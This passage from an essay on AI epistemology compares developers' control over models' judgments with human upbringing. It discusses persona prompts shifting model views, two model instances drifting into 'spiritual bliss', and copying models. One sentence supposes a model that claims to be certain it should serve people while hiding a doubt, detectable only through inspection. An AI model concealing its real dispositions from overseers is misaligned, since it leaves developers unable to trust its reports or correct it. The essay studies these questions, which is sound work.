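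Human institutions also reward loyalty and discourage doubt. Dale and Saad mention a child in a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she reaches a place where she can think freely. A developer may have more complete control, because they can retrain a model each time it expresses a doubt.

### What machines make easier

A developer can ask a model the same question many times from the same starting state, changing one thing each time. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this by putting a short sentence before their survey questions. Telling models "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards a more human-centred view of nature. Accountancy shouldn't affect a model's view of nature, whichever view is right. Researchers have found that wording, question order and alcohol can influence people's philosophical judgments, but people remember being asked before, so researchers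 can't repeat a question to the same person from the same starting state.

Someone running the experiment still has to judge which changes are irrelevant. The sentence "You are a philosopher" moved the models towards the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. That could be a distortion or the result of thinking harder, and further runs wouldn't show which. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the average similarity between a model's answers was 0.821 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.781 when the wording changed, but stability doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

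Developers can also compare many methods, as in Shulman's plan, whereas a person gets only one education. But agreement between systems can be hard to interpret. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two instances of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages, several models drifted into what Anthropic had called "spiritual bliss", a state of profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language. Models in this state gave the safest responses to a set of risky requests. Few people would conclude that the models had discovered the truth about reality. But the models' agreement and good behaviour both count in favour of that conclusion, so to reject it a developer has to judge what the models were saying.

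Finally, researchers can partly inspect what happens inside a model, in more detail than they can observe a thinking brain. This might reveal whether a model that claims to be certain it should serve people is hiding a doubt, but not whether the doubt is reasonable. Like reruns and comparisons, inspection supplies more data but no criterion. The data can still be enough to reject a method when everyone agrees that something irrelevant is driving its answers.

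### Kind and degree

The clearest difference in kind between machines and people is that models can be copied. A developer can, as often as they like, restore a saved model to its state before it first encountered Newcomb's problem, which nobody can do with a person. Copying makes controlled experiments possible, but a thousand copies that agree provide almost no independent evidence.

Developers have more control over a model's starting judgments than parents and schools have over a child's, but this is closer to a difference of degree than of kind. The developer owes a reason for choosing one starting judgment over another, and can't reply that the model was bound to have it. But that reason will rest on the developer's own judgments, which the developer did not choose any more than other people chose theirs.

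The remaining differences between people and machines are also of degree. Evolution gives people shared biases, institutions suppress their doubts, and governments adopt policies before anyone knows how they will turn out. Machines can make these problems worse by spreading one standard to millions of users. Both face the same circle between (A), which reasoning is good, and (B), how anyone can tell. A person thinking alone about Newcomb's problem and a developer with the results of a thousand reruns both need a reason to prefer one answer.
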